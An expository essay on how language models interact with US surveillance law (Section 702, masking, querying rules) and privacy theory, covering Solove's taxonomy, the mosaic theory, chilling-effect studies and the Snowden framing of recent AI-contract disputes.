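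On March 17, 2026, a FISA court judge renewed the program for a year but raised concerns about filters that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies used, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The American Prospect (2026) reported that the agencies had to redesign the filters to follow the rules on searching for Americans.

Critics want a judge to approve such searches in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes a December 2024 ruling by a federal court in Brooklyn that the government should have obtained a warrant, or shown that an exception applied, before searching for one man's messages. One defender of the program, quoted in Just Security, calls the decision an "outlier". Three appeals courts have held that the original collection of Americans'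 messages needs no warrant. Even if Congress required a warrant for searches, the requirement would protect only Americans.

### Patel's argument, rule by rule

Faiza Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, argued in Just Security in July 2026 that language models weaken retention limits, masking and querying rules. Her article is a legal analysis of what could happen. The agencies' configurations are secret, so she could not test whether any of it has happened.

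She expects a model to write reasons for retaining messages far faster than people could. A senior official would still have to sign some of these decisions, but may stop reading them closely if thousands arrive at once. Analysts may also keep more messages in case a model someday finds a connection they cannot see.

How serious this is depends on whether an official has to approve each message separately. Suppose 10 million messages are approaching the deadline and a model recommends keeping them all. At 30 seconds each, checking the recommendations would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 40 people. Human labor therefore still limits how much the agency can keep if the rules require a decision on each message, but hardly limits it if an official can approve a million at once. A model could also help an agency that wanted to delete irrelevant messages sooner.

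A 2014 law sets a five-year limit on how long agencies can keep messages they collect without a court order, as they do under Executive Order 12333. It exempts encrypted messages and those "reasonably believed to have a secret meaning". The exemption for secret meanings looks especially easy to stretch, because a language model asked whether an email about a wedding might be code for something else can nearly always suggest a possibility. Someone would have to decide whether that suggestion makes the belief reasonable.

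Patel argues that a model could undo masking by working out who "a U.S. person" is from the rest of a report. Analysts would not have to request the name, so there would be no record of a request. If a report said that an American with an apartment in John Target's city wrote to him about a deposit, a model with access to property records might identify the woman in Ohio. The 24,487 identities that the NSA revealed in 2025 would not include names obtained this way.

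The best public evidence for this step is the test in which Lermen and colleagues' agent probably identified some scientists from partly redacted interviews. Those scientists had described their research at length, whereas an intelligence report may give one sentence about an American. Analysts have always been able to guess, but the model makes guessing quicker, and the guess may be wrong. An analyst who relies on it, instead of sending a formal request to the agency that knows the answer, could open an investigation of another woman who owns an apartment in the same city.

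Patel's argument is strongest on querying. The extra protections begin when someone enters a term that identifies an American. A model can answer a general question with an American's name that nobody typed, and it can write and run further searches by itself. Patel concludes that a model with access to all Americans' messages can bypass limits on access to particular Americans' messages.

Part of the querying rule would still apply. Every search of Section 702 data must be likely to find foreign intelligence, whether or not it names an American, so a question about an ordinary domestic protest would be barred. But the protections Congress added in 2024 would not apply to a question without a name. They require the FBI to get prior approval for every search that uses an American's name or address, and auditors to check each one afterward. Searches that do not identify an American are only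 sampled occasionally. A question without a name could therefore lead to an American while receiving the lighter supervision meant for searches about foreigners.

It is also uncertain how the legal definition of a query applies to language models. In 2018, Congress defined a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. A lawyer could argue that a question in ordinary words is made of terms, or that a model which compares the meanings of whole messages does not use terms. The dispute over the participants filter supports the first reading, which is stricter. If choosing a person from a menu counts as a new search, having a model pick out that person's messages probably should too. But the filter had been in use for about ten years before the Justice Department questioned it.

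Executive Order 12333 offers less protection. According to Patel, the FBI has no specific rules for searching data collected under the order for information about Americans, beyond a general requirement that searches have a valid purpose and comply with the law. No court supervises the searches. There are fewer rules for a language model to weaken, and probably far more messages for it to read.

### Logging, automated oversight and purpose limits

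An agency can build a system that records every question put to a model, every search the model runs and every message it opens, which would be a better record than the law has usually required of human analysts. The system can also log a model's guess about a masked name, which nobody can do when an analyst makes the guess. The agency can also program the system not to name masked people, or to stop for approval when its results include an American.

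These measures work only if someone builds them in and checks the results. The campaign group Demand Progress says the government did not preserve an audit trail for the filter searches. The FBI could have recorded them from the start, but it had not thought of them as searches. An agency could make the same mistake with the searches a model runs before it answers a question.

The volume of searches is another difficulty. In 2025 the FBI used about 20 search terms for Americans a week for each of its seven auditors. If staff put the same number of questions to a model and it ran 50 searches for each, there would be about 1,000 searches a week per auditor. The bureau's old tool for running many searches at once caused a similar problem between 2019 and 2021, when a few bad decisions by its users produced tens of thousands of improper searches. Requiring a lawyer's approval for each batch largely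 solved this, but doing the same for a model would remove much of its speed advantage.

AI might also do some of the auditing. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, argues that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance, and that safeguards do not have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance. If somebody uses a model to profile a million people, a monitor that catches one misuse in a thousand should still raise about a thousand alarms.

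This is a good argument about mass profiling, but a monitor that weak would almost certainly miss a single improper search, so it offers little protection to an individual journalist or former spouse. An auditing model may also repeat the errors of the model it checks. It cannot discipline anyone, so people outside the chain of command would have to receive its alarms and be free to act on them.

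Defenders of the program can also reply that the limits on what it can be used for, including the ban on choosing foreign targets as a pretext, have not changed. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board repeated the 2014 conclusion that the program would be a poor tool for suppressing dissent, because it collects only the messages an American exchanges with foreign targets. The FISA court sometimes enforces the limits. In February 2025 it refused to approve collection on the drug trade until the NSA and CIA added a stricter standard for Americans' information to their rules.

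Purpose limits are the best answer to the claim that a model makes the rules meaningless, but they are weaker if officials define foreign intelligence broadly. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* points out that the Trump administration has designated some foreign activist groups as terrorist organizations and ordered investigations of American groups' foreign ties. An official could then argue that a question about a protest in Chicago concerns foreign intelligence. The official could make this argument without a model, but a model would let them apply it to many more people.

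### Oversight bodies and proposed rules in late 2026

Some of the bodies that would check such uses are weaker than others. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving Beth Williams as its only member and the board unable to hold a vote. Its April 2026 report on Section 702 is therefore a staff report without the approval of a full board. The board's weakness also matters to Europeans, because the European Commission counted the board among the safeguards when it approved data transfers to the United States.

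Since 2024, at least one outside expert must take part in the FISA court's yearly review of Section 702, and certain members of Congress may attend, though the procedures limit how many. The public has less access to the court's work. The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review important opinions for release, but the March 2026 opinion on filters had not appeared by late November. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the opinion on November 24. The opinion might show how the court treats software that picks out one American's messages after a search, which is the closest known precedent for a language model.

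Rules written specifically for AI are limited. In 2024 Biden issued a memorandum and a framework on AI in national security, with requirements for assessing risks. Patel thought they left the agencies too much discretion and did not address models' effects on minimization. Trump rescinded both on June 5, 2026. The policy that replaced them says that uses of AI must respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how agencies should ensure this. It scheduled a more detailed framework for September. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for national security.

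In Congress, most proposals would restrict access to data rather than the use of models. Tech Justice Law and more than 130 other organizations cited the power of AI when they asked Congress to restrict agencies' purchases of data, which the Government Surveillance Reform Act would do. But if the Act's warrant requirement for searches applies only when someone enters an American's name or address, a model could still find that person in response to a general question.

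Patel supports the bill but wants Congress to go further. She proposes that agencies disclose how they train their models, how well the models perform and how they affect Americans. They would also have to show that retention limits, masking and querying rules still work when analysts use a model. An agency could test masking, for instance, by giving its model old reports and counting how many hidden names it recovers.

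## Which privacy harms are old and which are new

Whether language models have created new privacy harms depends partly on how finely one divides the old ones. The telegram program of 1945 and a model that reads everybody's email cause the same harm if being watched is a single harm. But if recording people and drawing conclusions about them are separate harms, drawing conclusions has changed much more than recording.

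### Solove's taxonomy

Much of the debate uses a list of privacy problems by Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University. In 1960, the legal scholar William Prosser described four kinds of privacy violation, such as publicizing private facts, and American courts widely adopted his categories. Solove (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, argued that technology had since produced many more. He identified sixteen problems in four groups, which Time's *What Is ‘Privacy’* lists as follows.

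| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Collecting information | Surveillance, interrogation |
| Processing it | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion |
| Spreading it | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion |
| Invading private life | Intrusion, interference with personal decisions |

Aggregation, secondary use and exclusion matter most for language models. The nurse in Phoenix, whose weather app passed her location to data brokers, can illustrate all three. Suppose she also has a pharmacy loyalty card and posts under a false name in an online health forum.

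Aggregation means combining scattered facts about a person to reveal more than each does alone. The nurse's phone records a visit to a neurology clinic every third Thursday. Her loyalty card shows that she bought a pill organizer and cutlery for people with a weak grip. She has asked in the forum how long a tremor takes to respond to medication. A program that connects the three records might conclude that she has Parkinson's disease, when the patient is actually her father, whom she drives to the clinic.

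Secondary use means using information for a purpose other than the one the person supplied it for. The nurse shared her location to get a forecast and wrote her posts to get advice. If her hospital uses either to decide whether to promote her, that is secondary use, even if its conclusion is correct.

Exclusion means keeping people from knowing how others use their data and from having any say in it. The nurse doesn't know that the file exists, so she can't point out that the patient is her father.

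None of these problems began with AI. Willis Ware's committee was worried about all three in 1973. Solove (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, describes an older case of secondary use, in which the government used data from the 1940 census to help intern Japanese Americans. Aggregation also worked with ordinary statistics. By 2012 the retailer Target was predicting which customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. In the best-known story, a man complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, then learned that she was pregnant. That story comes from an unnamed employee's recollection, but Target's statistician had described the prediction method.

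Target's method needed a table of purchases, and a similar program could have used the nurse's clinic visits. It could not have done much with her forum posts until somebody read them and recorded their topics. A language model can do that reading, so written posts can now be used as evidence for the same kind of inference.

Solove thinks this exposes a weakness in privacy law, which mostly regulates the collection of data and does much less to regulate the facts that organizations infer. His example is a federal law that forbids employers to request or buy genetic information about their workers. Such a rule may achieve little if software can infer a protected fact from unprotected ones.

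Angel and Calo (2024) criticize Solove's list. They argue that scholars gave up on defining privacy and now study whatever courts or other scholars call privacy. They think a definition would help distinguish privacy violations from other harms, such as manipulation of consumers. In *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), Solove replies by comparing privacy problems to games, which, as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein observed, have no single feature in common but resemble one another in overlapping ways. He believes that judges with a narrow definition overlook serious harms that don't fit it.

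Solove's sixteen categories are too loose to be a good way of telling old privacy harms from new ones, though he may be right about what helps judges. Nearly any new practice will fit a list without firm boundaries, so finding a category for something a language model does is little evidence that the harm is old.

### Practical obscurity

Courts began to recognize the danger of aggregation long before language models existed. The most important early case concerned the FBI's rap sheets, which summarize a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. By the late 1980s the bureau had them on more than 24 million people.

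A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had identified the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three of the men after they had died but withheld that of Charles Medico, who was still alive. The journalists replied that they wanted only matters of public record. Anybody could look up arrests and convictions at the right courthouse.

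In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FBI. It saw a great difference between records scattered among courthouses and police stations across the country and a summary of them in one place. The Court therefore held that Medico had a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of his record. Such obscurity protects people only because the available information takes too much effort to find or combine. The Court also found support in state law, since 47 states restricted access to summaries of criminal histories even though the individual events were public.

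The *Reporters Committee* decision is good authority for the idea that making information easier to find can itself injure someone, but it does much less to limit surveillance. The case was about what the FBI had to release to the public under the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody asked the Court whether the FBI should have compiled the records. *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), a U.S. Department of Justice newsletter article, called the ruling "a strikingly broad victory for the Government". The FBI kept its 24 million files, while journalists lost a way of checking on a defense contractor, which shows that obscurity can also protect people from legitimate scrutiny.

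The Court worried about a central file, but a language model that searches the web can assemble a summary on request, even if nobody has built such a file. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe asking ChatGPT's research tool for the name of a particular person's cat. It found the name in a comment in a web page's code. The name was already public, but it had been safe in practice because nobody would have looked there. Exposing it can be a security risk because many websites use a pet's name as a security question for resetting a password.

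### The mosaic theory

The mosaic theory holds that a series of observations can invade privacy even if no single observation does. The US government was the first to use the idea, and used it to keep its own secrets. From the 1970s, its lawyers argued that agencies should be able to withhold harmless-looking documents because a foreign intelligence service might fit them together like the tiles of a mosaic. Courts often accepted this argument.

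In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington applied similar reasoning to the police. Officers who suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine had attached a GPS device to a car he used and tracked it for 28 days. The court reasoned that a stranger might see him drive to a particular address but would not see every trip he made in a month. The judges pointed out that a full record can show whether someone goes to church every week, drinks heavily or is having an affair.

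The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), mainly because the officers had physically attached the device to the car. But five of the nine justices wrote or joined separate opinions that treated long-term tracking as a problem in itself. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the tracking had surely become a search before the fourth week ended, though he did not say exactly when. *Carpenter* later drew on those opinions.

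Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, objected in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts cannot tell when a series of police steps becomes a search. Courts had always examined each step separately, so an officer could know beforehand whether it required a warrant. Under the mosaic theory, a step that was lawful when taken may later become part of an unlawful search. Kerr wrote that judges would have to decide how many days of surveillance are too many, whether the count restarts after a break, and whether to combine two weeks of GPS tracking with one week of phone records or with another agency's photographs. If the whole became a search, they would also have to decide whether to throw out all the evidence or only the last part.

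These are real difficulties, and *Carpenter* did not settle how many days are too many. But courts sometimes deal with such problems by choosing a number. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that after releasing a suspect who has asked for a lawyer, police must wait 14 days before trying to question him again, though the Constitution doesn't mention that number. *Chatrie* avoided the problem for phone locations by protecting even two hours of location data.

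Language models make Kerr's questions harder. The police in *Jones* had to keep watching for 28 days. With a language model, an agency that has stored years of messages, purchases and locations can assemble the mosaic in a minute, from pieces it may have acquired lawfully and for unrelated reasons. Because the agency collects nothing new, it takes no new step outside its own computers that a court could examine.

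Kerr argued in 2001, writing about encryption, that this kind of work should not count as a search, because the Fourth Amendment regulates how the government obtains a communication, not whether it understands it. Police who lawfully possess a letter don't need a warrant to decipher messy handwriting. Solove agrees that it would be silly to require one for translating a note from French, but replies that a rule that makes sense for handwriting would also let the government use AI to identify the people in data that carries no names. He argues that some line is necessary, even though nobody can show exactly where it should be. The December 2024 ruling in Brooklyn, which treated a search of stored messages as separate from their collection, is one attempt to draw such a line.

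### Effects on what people read and say

Surveillance may harm people even if nobody uses the information. People who think they are being watched may avoid reading about a subject or keep an opinion to themselves, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about the Army's monitoring of civilian protesters, the Supreme Court held that merely feeling deterred was not enough to bring a lawsuit. The Snowden disclosures let researchers look for such changes in behavior, because millions of people learned about the programs in the same week.

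*Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, compared monthly page views for 48 Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, over 32 months in all. Penney chose articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda, car bombs and the Taliban, based on keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had been rising, but they dropped abruptly that June, by between 20 and 30 percent depending on the calculation, and then trended downward. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

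The comparison groups make it less likely that people were simply using Wikipedia less, but they don't rule out a change in readers' interest in terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have made readers unusually curious about it just before the disclosures. Penney also had only monthly totals, which did not identify readers or their motives, and the counts available at the time left out Wikipedia's mobile site.

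In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied how Google searches changed after the Snowden disclosures. They paid people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out about the search. They then tracked the popularity of those terms in eleven countries. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 percentage points after the disclosures. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally embarrassing terms. In a later version covering 41 countries, they found that some of the decline was in searches about health, where not searching might harm people.

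This study covers many more subjects than Penney's, and the effect is much smaller. The two results don't conflict, because Penney examined only topics close to terrorism, where the reaction should be strongest. Google's public data measure a term's popularity relative to other searches, not how many people searched for it, so a small change could have other causes.

Elizabeth Stoycheff ran an experiment, which can help separate cause from coincidence. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), she showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State. Some of them first saw a reminder that the NSA might monitor what they did online. She asked whether they would comment on the post, share it or like it, and whether they thought most Americans agreed with them. The reminder mainly discouraged people who believed both that their opinion was unpopular and that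 the government's surveillance was justified. People who considered the surveillance unjustified were less affected.

Her participants only predicted how they would respond to a hypothetical post, and 255 people is a small sample for a finding about particular subgroups. Still, the three studies used different methods and their results are mostly consistent. They support the modest claim that publicity about surveillance made some people somewhat more cautious for a time. They do not show that surveillance people never hear about has this effect.

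All three concern reactions to programs in which, as far as the public knew, computers collected the data and people read a little of it. Schneier writes that people under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves, and that spying by AI will make this worse. That is plausible, since someone who believes software understands every message has more reason to be cautious than someone who thinks it looks for keywords, but he offers no measurement of the added effect.

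### 321 incidents involving AI

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to separate old privacy harms from new ones. The researchers began with a public database of controversies about AI and algorithms, maintained by journalism professionals, which held 1,049 cases on August 16, 2023. The database labeled 364 of these as privacy issues. The researchers removed those that did not involve AI or had not affected real users, which left 310. They also checked a random tenth of the cases without that label and found 11 more.

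They compared each of the 321 incidents with Solove's 2006 list and gave AI one of three roles. AI "created" a risk if the technology was what fundamentally made it possible. AI "exacerbated" a risk if the risk had another root cause but AI increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity. In the third role, AI did not meaningfully change the risk. AI had created or worsened at least one risk in 298 incidents, or 92.8 percent.

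| Problem | Incidents | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 150 | Worsened 134, did not change 16 |
| Exclusion | 149 | Worsened 73, did not change 76 |
| Identification | 124 | Created new forms in all of them |
| Aggregation | 49 | Created new forms in all of them |
| Secondary use | 39 | Worsened 33, did not change 6 |
| Judging character from faces or voices | 27 | Created a new category |
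| Exposure | 17 | Created new forms in all of them |

One incident can appear in several rows. Lee and colleagues found that AI had worsened the risk in most of the 150 surveillance cases, because developers wanted more data and because cameras, microphones and phones could collect it in more places. They did not find that AI had created the risk in any of them. They classed aggregation differently because, although people had always been able to combine facts by hand, AI did so in new ways in the aggregation incidents. For example, one company scanned thousands of social media posts to estimate whether a babysitter was likely to use drugs.

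The distinction between the two rows is weaker than it looks. In 23 of the 49 aggregation cases, the researchers cited the scale at which AI worked as their reason for saying it had created the risk. Under their own definition, greater scale is a sign that AI worsened a risk, and they classed surveillance that way. Only ten aggregation cases involved forecasting what someone would do, which has a better claim to be new, but lenders had been using statistics to predict who would repay a loan since the 1950s.

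Two people separately coded a sample of 65 incidents and agreed very closely on which problems each one involved. They decided through discussion whether AI had created or worsened each problem, so the study has no independent check on the judgment that matters most for telling old harms from new ones.

Cases entered the database because somebody had complained about an algorithm and a journalist had noticed, so the 93 percent does not measure the share of AI products that harm privacy or the share of privacy harms that AI changes. The database omits unreported uses of AI and privacy violations in which nobody mentioned AI. Its records also stop less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, so they contain little about language models. Many involve facial recognition, and one of the surveillance examples is Xinjiang's policing platform, much of which ran on simple rules.

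Some of the same researchers later built a tool that helps developers find privacy risks in their products. In *PRIVY*, the paper describing the tool, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that experts widely see AI's privacy risks as "extensions and amplifications of long-standing privacy concerns". They also say that AI creates risks. Both statements fit their data, because a risk that AI creates can be a new form of an old harm, such as aggregation.

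### Continuity, degree and kind

Solove is the best-known defender of the view that AI's privacy problems continue earlier ones. He warns against "AI exceptionalism", the belief that AI is so special that its privacy problems have nothing to do with those that came before. He argues that AI's problems are old ones, remixed and often much enlarged, and that AI is a future privacy scholars had long predicted.

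Solove insists on this for a practical reason. If lawmakers believe that AI is the problem, they may pass a law about AI and leave the rules on data brokers, consent and government access unchanged. He compares this to adding a story to a building with bad foundations. He is right about much of what agencies do today. The IRS and Medicaid data exchanges used ordinary record matching, so a law that regulated only AI would not have covered them.

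But Solove accepts that scale matters. He writes that AI can increase surveillance "to an extent that significantly alters the situation". He disagrees with those who see AI as a break from the past mainly about what lawmakers should do.

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani tried to measure how much a change in degree matters by estimating what it cost police to follow a suspect using different methods. A covert tail by five officers in cars cost $275 an hour. Over 28 days, a GPS device cost about 36 cents an hour, and getting a phone's location from its carrier could cost as little as 4 cents. The last two columns of the table apply those prices to a police budget.

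| Method | Cost per hour | One person for 28 days | People followed for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five officers in cars | $275 | $184,800 | 5 |
| GPS device on a car | $0.36 | about $240 | about 4,100 |
| Location from a phone carrier | $0.04 | about $30 | more than 30,000 |

Bankston and Soltani argued that the high cost of surveillance had protected people's privacy more reliably than the law had. As a rough test, they proposed that courts treat a new method as a search if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, because it then upsets people's reasonable expectations of privacy.

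Reading emails that an agency already holds easily passes that test, because language models made it more than three thousand times cheaper, on the estimates given earlier. Building a profile of a named person from public sources does not pass, because it became only about five times cheaper.

The test has a weakness that resembles Kerr's objection to the mosaic theory. If the price of a method halves every year, it never falls tenfold in a single year, but it does over four years. Solove connects this with an old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing enough grains one at a time eventually does. Bankston and Soltani could avoid the problem by always comparing the price with a fixed starting point, such as the cost of having officers do the work. A judge would still have to choose that starting point, and a tenfold threshold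 is no less arbitrary than a ninefold or twelvefold one.

The puzzle does not show that heaps and single grains are the same. The lack of an exact boundary does not mean that nothing important has changed.

Schneier argues that surveillance has changed twice. First, once companies and governments could store everybody's data cheaply, they could look back through a person's past and search for suspects they could not yet name. For example, they could search for pairs of phones that approached each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart, which might indicate a secret meeting. The second change is AI, which he expects to make similar searches of conversations possible. An agency could map an organization by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing who receives those instructions from them. It could also identify a person's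 closest friends by finding out who hears that person's secrets.

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is a partial counterexample. In 1989 it had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. It opened letters, bugged homes and recruited people to report on their friends. A government willing to pay for enough human labor could therefore come close to mass spying. The harm to the people the Stasi spied on was at least as bad as anything Schneier describes.

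Even a large fall in the cost of surveillance mostly does not create a new harm for the person being watched. A man the police follow for a month loses about the same amount of privacy whether they use five cars or a GPS device, though he is more likely to notice the cars.

The new harm falls on people whom nobody has spied on. They lose the protection that limits on money and staff used to give them, even if they never notice. A police force that can afford to follow only five people has to choose them, and a supervisor will probably ask why it chose those five. If it can follow 30,000, it can include people about whom it has only a vague suspicion. The Stasi also needed the cooperation of a quarter of a million people, any of whom might have refused, and few governments would accept the expense. When software does the work, a government needs far fewer willing people.

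That loss harms the public in a way that individual cases don't show well. The Supreme Court recognized something similar in 1989, when it treated the difficulty of finding Charles Medico's records as worth protecting even though every record was public. It is reasonable to call the harm new for democracies that never had a secret police like the Stasi, but misleading to suggest that nobody had experienced it before.

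### Harms that seem new

Fabricated intimate images are the strongest candidate for a harm that AI created. The harm Solove calls exposure once required something real, such as a hidden camera or a stolen photograph. Software can now produce a convincing sexual image of a woman from an ordinary picture of her face. Ten of the 17 exposure incidents that Lee and colleagues found involved generating or reconstructing images in this way. In January 2023, in one of these incidents, the streamer QTCinderella pleaded with her followers to stop sharing links to a site that sold fake pornography of her and other women.

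People pasted faces onto other bodies long before AI could fabricate intimate images, but it took some skill and the results rarely fooled anyone. More importantly, people could once reduce the risk of exposure by never posing for an intimate photograph, but now they would have to remove every picture of their face from the internet. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or fabricated.

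This harm, like voice cloning, has little to do with mass surveillance, since nobody has to watch the victim. Solove describes a mother who received a call in which her daughter seemed to be crying for help and a man demanded a million dollars. The daughter was safe, and criminals had used AI to imitate her voice. Fraud is old, but until recently a mother could trust herself to recognize her own child's voice.

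Chatbots can also invent facts about real people. ChatGPT once falsely described a law professor as a sexual harasser. Liability for defamation normally depends on what the speaker knew or should have known, which is hard to apply when no person composed the statement. In surveillance, an analyst could mistake an invented fact for a real finding. A mistaken entry in an FBI rap sheet usually had a source that could be traced, such as a clerk who confused two people with similar names, while an invented fact may have no source.

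Lee and colleagues had to add only one category to Solove's list, the use of AI to infer character, sexual orientation or criminality from someone's face or voice. They named it after phrenology and physiognomy, discredited practices that were popular in the nineteenth century. The idea is therefore old, but AI makes it look scientific and lets an organization apply it to anyone whose photograph it has. Much of the harm comes from people believing the results.

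A language model can also reveal personal data from its training data. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot trained on real conversations, repeated some people's names and home addresses to strangers without having been hacked. Computer scientists have studied this problem a great deal, perhaps too much. Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92 percent dealt with training data that models memorize or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Less than 8 percent dealt with inference, aggregation or AI agents that leak what they have access to, which Mireshghallah and Li consider the more pressing dangers.

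Conversations with chatbots are a new kind of record. People tell chatbots about symptoms, marriages and legal troubles in more detail than they would type into a search engine, and the companies often keep the text. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic began keeping consumers' chats for up to five years for use in training, unless users opted out. That year, a court order in a lawsuit by The New York Times made OpenAI preserve even chats that users had deleted. If a government demanded such records, disclosure to the authorities would be an old harm, but much of what it obtained would be thoughts that people had never before written down for a company to store.

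## How the Snowden disclosures were used in arguments about AI

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic publicly clashed over a contract term that barred mass surveillance of Americans. Within days, commentators were explaining the dispute using terms that most people had first learned from Edward Snowden's documents, such as "incidental collection" and Executive Order 12333.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some facts and remedies stand out. For example, a journalist could accurately present a military AI contract as the next PRISM or as a disagreement over procurement. Readers of the first version will probably wonder about secret legal opinions and want warrants and disclosure. Readers of the second will ask who should control equipment that the military has bought, and the obvious remedy is another supplier.

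### Vocabulary, institutions and opinion

People who say that Snowden shaped the debate about AI may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: that people in the debate use vocabulary from 2013, that they inherited laws and organizations from that time, or that the disclosures changed what the public thinks about AI.

When the technology policy site Techdirt attacked OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it drew much of its argument from material published in 2013 and 2014. It quoted at length from the EFF's 2013 explanation of the word "target". It also quoted a 2014 article on Executive Order 12333 by John Napier Tye, a former State Department official.

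It is also well documented that some of the lawyers and laws involved in arguments about AI were part of earlier surveillance disputes. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked a federal appeals court for permission to file a brief supporting Anthropic (*Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*, 2026). The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists Ashley Gorski and Patrick Toomey as their lawyers. Both had earlier represented the Wikimedia Foundation in its lawsuit over upstream collection, which relied on Snowden's documents. But Anthropic also had support from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, most of whom had no part in the earlier disputes. Some of the laws, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance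 Act of 1978 and the executive order of 1981, are also much older than the disclosures, which mainly showed the public how the agencies interpreted them.

### What surveys can show

Opinion about surveillance changed after 2013. In a 2011 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center in Chicago, 47 percent of Americans favored letting the government read emails between people outside the United States without a warrant, and 30 percent opposed it. By 2021, 27 percent favored it and 46 percent opposed it. The disclosures probably contributed to the change, but ten years without another attack on the scale of September 11 may have contributed too.

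Party loyalty also affects how people answer survey questions about surveillance. The Pew Research Center found that 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats accepted NSA surveillance in January 2006, under a Republican president. In June 2013, under a Democratic president, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats did. The two surveys described somewhat different programs, but the wording alone is unlikely to have moved the parties in opposite directions.

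Surveys about AI are weaker evidence of Snowden's influence. In 2023 Pew found that 71 percent of Americans worried about how the government used data about them, up from 64 percent in 2019, and that most of the increase came from Republicans. Among people who had heard of AI, 70 percent had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. That increase came ten years after Snowden's disclosures and a few months after ChatGPT's release, so new AI products are a more likely explanation than the disclosures.

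Two content analyses, which classified large numbers of news articles, also did not measure whether the Snowden disclosures affected opinion about AI. Karin Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues at Cardiff University studied British newspapers after the disclosures and concluded that much of the coverage treated surveillance as a normal part of protecting national security. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of New York Times articles about AI, up to 2016, and found growing worry about losing control of it.

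This evidence does not prove that Snowden changed what people think about AI. An experiment could test this by reminding a random half of the participants about the NSA programs before asking everyone about AI. Elizabeth Stoycheff used this design, with a reminder about surveillance, to study self-censorship, but she did not ask about AI.

### Snowden's warnings and Nakasone's appointment

Snowden began connecting mass surveillance with AI before ChatGPT existed. In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), he wrote that a surveillance camera equipped with AI could become something close to an automated police officer. In an interview in March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, he worried that governments would combine records of people's browsing, movements and heart rates and apply AI to them. In June 2023 he told The Guardian that what he had exposed looked like "child's play" compared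 with current capabilities.

These are informed opinions, but they are weaker evidence than the documents Snowden disclosed. He has not worked for the NSA since 2013 and has published nothing from inside the agency about its use of language models.

Snowden's best-known remark on AI came in June 2024, when OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board. Nakasone, a retired general, had led the NSA from 2018 until early 2024. Snowden told people never to trust OpenAI or its products, said there could be only one reason for the appointment, and called it "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth". Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote drily that hiring a former NSA director made sense because mass surveillance would be AI's biggest application.

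OpenAI gave another reason for appointing Nakasone, saying he would help protect its systems from increasingly sophisticated attackers. He joined the board's safety and security committee. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in stealing advanced models, and the NSA defends American networks as well as spying on foreign ones. Nakasone also took over the agency five years after Snowden left it.

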